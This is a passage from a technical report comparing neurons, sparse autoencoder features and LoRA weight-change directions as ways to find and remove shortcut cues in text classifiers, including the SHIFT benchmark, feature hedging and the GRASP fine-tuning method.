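By this formula, the features that Marks and colleagues chose by hand would score (88.5 − 61.9) / (93.0 − 61.9) = 0.86, and the 55 neurons would score 0.44. Features chosen automatically can score far lower. Gadgil, Lin and Lee (2026), in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the test on Pythia-70M, with autoencoders for a single layer and 20 features removed. Their best method trains eight autoencoders in sequence, each on what the earlier ones failed to reconstruct. For professors and nurses, it scored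 0.066 and one large autoencoder with as many features scored 0.047, but the confidence intervals overlapped. For architects and journalists, the scores were 0.013 and 0.006. Restricting the search to one layer probably explains much of the gap from 0.86, since SHIFT could also remove the word features at the model's input.

Brzozowski and Chung report better scores on Pythia-160M when they force the direction that detects each feature to align with the direction that represents it. On Gemma-2-2B, their method was slightly worse than ordinary training when few features were active at once and better when many were.

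Such differences may not mean much. Chanin (2026) audited the test in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and advises against using it. On one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, scores varied enough across random seeds that two single runs need to differ by about 0.03 when ten features are removed, and by about 0.09 when 500 are, before the difference can be distinguished from seed noise.

The more serious problem appeared on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Chanin built a perfect autoencoder by hand, giving it the true directions and activations of the 4,096 most frequent features. With ten features removed, it scored below 11 of the 35 trained autoencoders. With 500 removed, scores correlated at −0.64 with how closely an autoencoder's directions matched the true ones, so better autoencoders tended to score worse. One possible reason is that a perfect autoencoder needs only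 one feature to represent the shortcut, so removing nine more can only do harm.

Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, came closer to a two-sided test by removing autoencoder features from Gemma-2-9B and measuring both its stereotypes and its ability to recognise demographic groups. Removing the features with the highest attribution scores reduced race and gender stereotypes about professions, and the model could still recognise the groups from names. For stereotypes about education, removing features chosen by correlation worked better.

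### When an autoencoder merges the two cues

When a shortcut makes a cue and a label occur together, an autoencoder may fail to separate them. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) shows this with two true features and an autoencoder that has room for only one.

Let the true features be directions a and b, at right angles and of length 1, and suppose b never occurs without a. In a set of reviews, a might be praise and b a director's name that appears only in favourable reviews. Praise occurs alone in 30% of cases, both occur in 10%, and neither occurs in the rest. The autoencoder's single direction is v = a cos θ + b sin θ, so θ = 0 means that it represents praise alone. It reconstructs x as (v · x) v, with an average squared error of

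error(θ) = 0.3 sin²θ + 0.1 (1 − sin 2θ).

At θ = 0 the error is 0.100. The derivative, 0.3 sin 2θ − 0.2 cos 2θ, is zero when tan 2θ = 2/3, or θ ≈ 17°, where the error is 0.070. The best direction is about 0.96a + 0.29b, which is mostly praise with some of the director's name. If praise and the name occur together in 30% of cases and praise occurs alone in 10%, the best angle is about 40°, and the direction is an almost even mixture (0.76a + 0.65b).

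A person who reads the texts that activate this feature most strongly would see favourable reviews and call it "praise". Removing the feature to get rid of its part of the shortcut would also remove the real evidence. Chanin and colleagues call this merging "feature hedging". The sparsity penalty doesn't prevent it here, because the name never appears without praise, so including the name doesn't make the feature activate on more texts.

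They also trained autoencoders on looser relationships between the two features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder's direction was correct. When b was more likely with a (20%) than without it (10%), the autoencoder merged them under a weak sparsity penalty but not under a strong one. When b was less likely with a, the autoencoder mixed in a negative amount of b, and a stronger penalty didn't help.

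When the autoencoder had room for both features, it learned them correctly if they were only correlated. But if a specific feature occurs only alongside a more general one, a wider autoencoder has a different fault called feature absorption, in which the general feature stops activating whenever the specific one does. In Gemma-2-2B, hedging fell steeply as Chanin and colleagues widened the autoencoder from 128 to 65,536 features, though it never reached zero. *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization* (2026) also reports that autoencoders form shortcuts of their own when features occur together, and proposes randomly masking parts of the input during training.

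The risk depends on the correlation in the autoencoder's training text, which need not be the classifier's training data. SHIFT's autoencoders were not trained on the biased biographies, so their training text included many male nurses and female professors, or at least many men and women in other roles. The risk would be much greater for an autoencoder trained only on SST-2, where "Spielberg" appears mostly in positive texts.

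### An autoencoder on a fine-tuned BERT

The work closest to this report's subject is *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, in which Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026) present SAEfarer, a tool for inspecting fine-tuned text classifiers. They trained a sparse autoencoder on a BERT model fine-tuned to sort news articles into four topics. The autoencoder turns each 768-number vector into 6,144 features, of which only eight can be active at one token.

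To find suspicious features among thousands, the tool collects the articles that activate each feature and counts the classifier's right and wrong predictions on them. A user can rank the features by, for example, the share of their articles that the classifier labels "business" when the correct label is "science and technology". Like NeuronTune, the tool looks for units associated with errors, but it also lets the user read what activates a feature before deciding what to do about it.

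Some features were hard to interpret. One activated most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general. Another activated on text about the space shuttle and, more weakly, on a sentence in which someone "shuttled" between places. Five doctoral students who each tried the tool for half an hour liked the rankings, but some found features they could not interpret or whose behaviour they could not reproduce with their own sentences. Some features with high error rates may reflect wrong labels in the data rather than shortcuts.

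Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that their rankings are only correlations. They removed no features, so their study shows only that a fine-tuned BERT can yield partly readable features. It does not show that the classifier depends on those features or that shortcut and causal cues have separate features.

### Blocking a direction during fine-tuning

Another option is to stop the shortcut from entering the model. Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning*, look for it in the weight changes that fine-tuning makes. They use LoRA, a common way of fine-tuning that adds a small learned correction ΔW to each of many weight matrices. Any such correction is a sum of simple terms, in order of size:

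ΔW = σ₁ u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂ u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each term detects one direction in its input (v) and writes one direction to its output (u). Suppose every training example shares an unwanted trait, such as a political slant, while the task varies. The trait pushes the weights the same way each time and the task pushes them in many ways, so the largest term should represent the trait.

Their method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once in the ordinary way, records u₁ and v₁ for every matrix, and discards the result. It then fine-tunes the original model again, removing that component from each gradient g:

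g ← g − (u₁ᵀ g v₁) u₁v₁ᵀ.

The model keeps whatever it already represented along this direction but can't easily learn to rely on it more. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. Two of them, insecure code and bad medical advice, are known to make a model trained on them give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The third contains financial posts, 70% of which lean politically right while the rest are neutral.

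| Training data | Unwanted effect, ordinary | Unwanted effect, GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 4.0% harmful answers | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | 2.7% harmful answers | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 |
| Financial posts | 0.473 probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 |

On the code data, removing labelled directions from the activations during training left 0.5% of answers harmful and gave a task score of 84.8%. A version that used autoencoder features left 2.4% harmful and scored 87.3%. GRASP did better on both measures without labels. The financial result is less impressive than it looks, because before any fine-tuning the model scored 1.69 on financial content and had a 0.336 probability of giving a right-leaning answer. GRASP undid a little over half of the political drift and only part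 of the damage to the answers.

GRASP might not work for negation or word overlap, because it relies on the unwanted trait being stronger and more uniform than the task. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues chose datasets where that is plausible. But in entailment data, only some pairs contain a negation and the task has just three labels, so the largest term in the weight change might be the task itself. Even if that term did represent negation, blocking it could stop the classifier from learning when "not" does create a contradiction.

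### What each unit costs

Neurons are already part of the model, as are attention heads, which carried the actors' names in the GPT-2 classifiers of Eshuijs and colleagues. Autoencoders must first be trained on a large amount of text. Brzozowski and Chung used 50 million tokens for their main experiments, and Gadgil and colleagues used up to 800 million. Searching the learned features is then quick. Yin and colleagues report that SHIFT took about 4 minutes on Pythia-70M and 15 on Gemma-2-9B. Their own method, which ranks features by regression instead of by intervention, took less than 2 minutes on either model, with similar accuracy. These figures don't include the time a person needs to read and judge the 41 to 71 features.

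| Unit | Cost | What it has separated |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron | None to obtain, but hard for a person to judge | Gender from profession, in part |
| Autoencoder feature | Training an autoencoder, then reading dozens of features | Gender from profession, on frozen models |
| Direction in a weight change | A second round of fine-tuning, no labels | A trait shared by most training examples from a varied task |

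Each fine-tuned BERT classifier may need its own autoencoder, because an autoencoder is trained on the activations of one layer of one model, and fine-tuning changes those activations.
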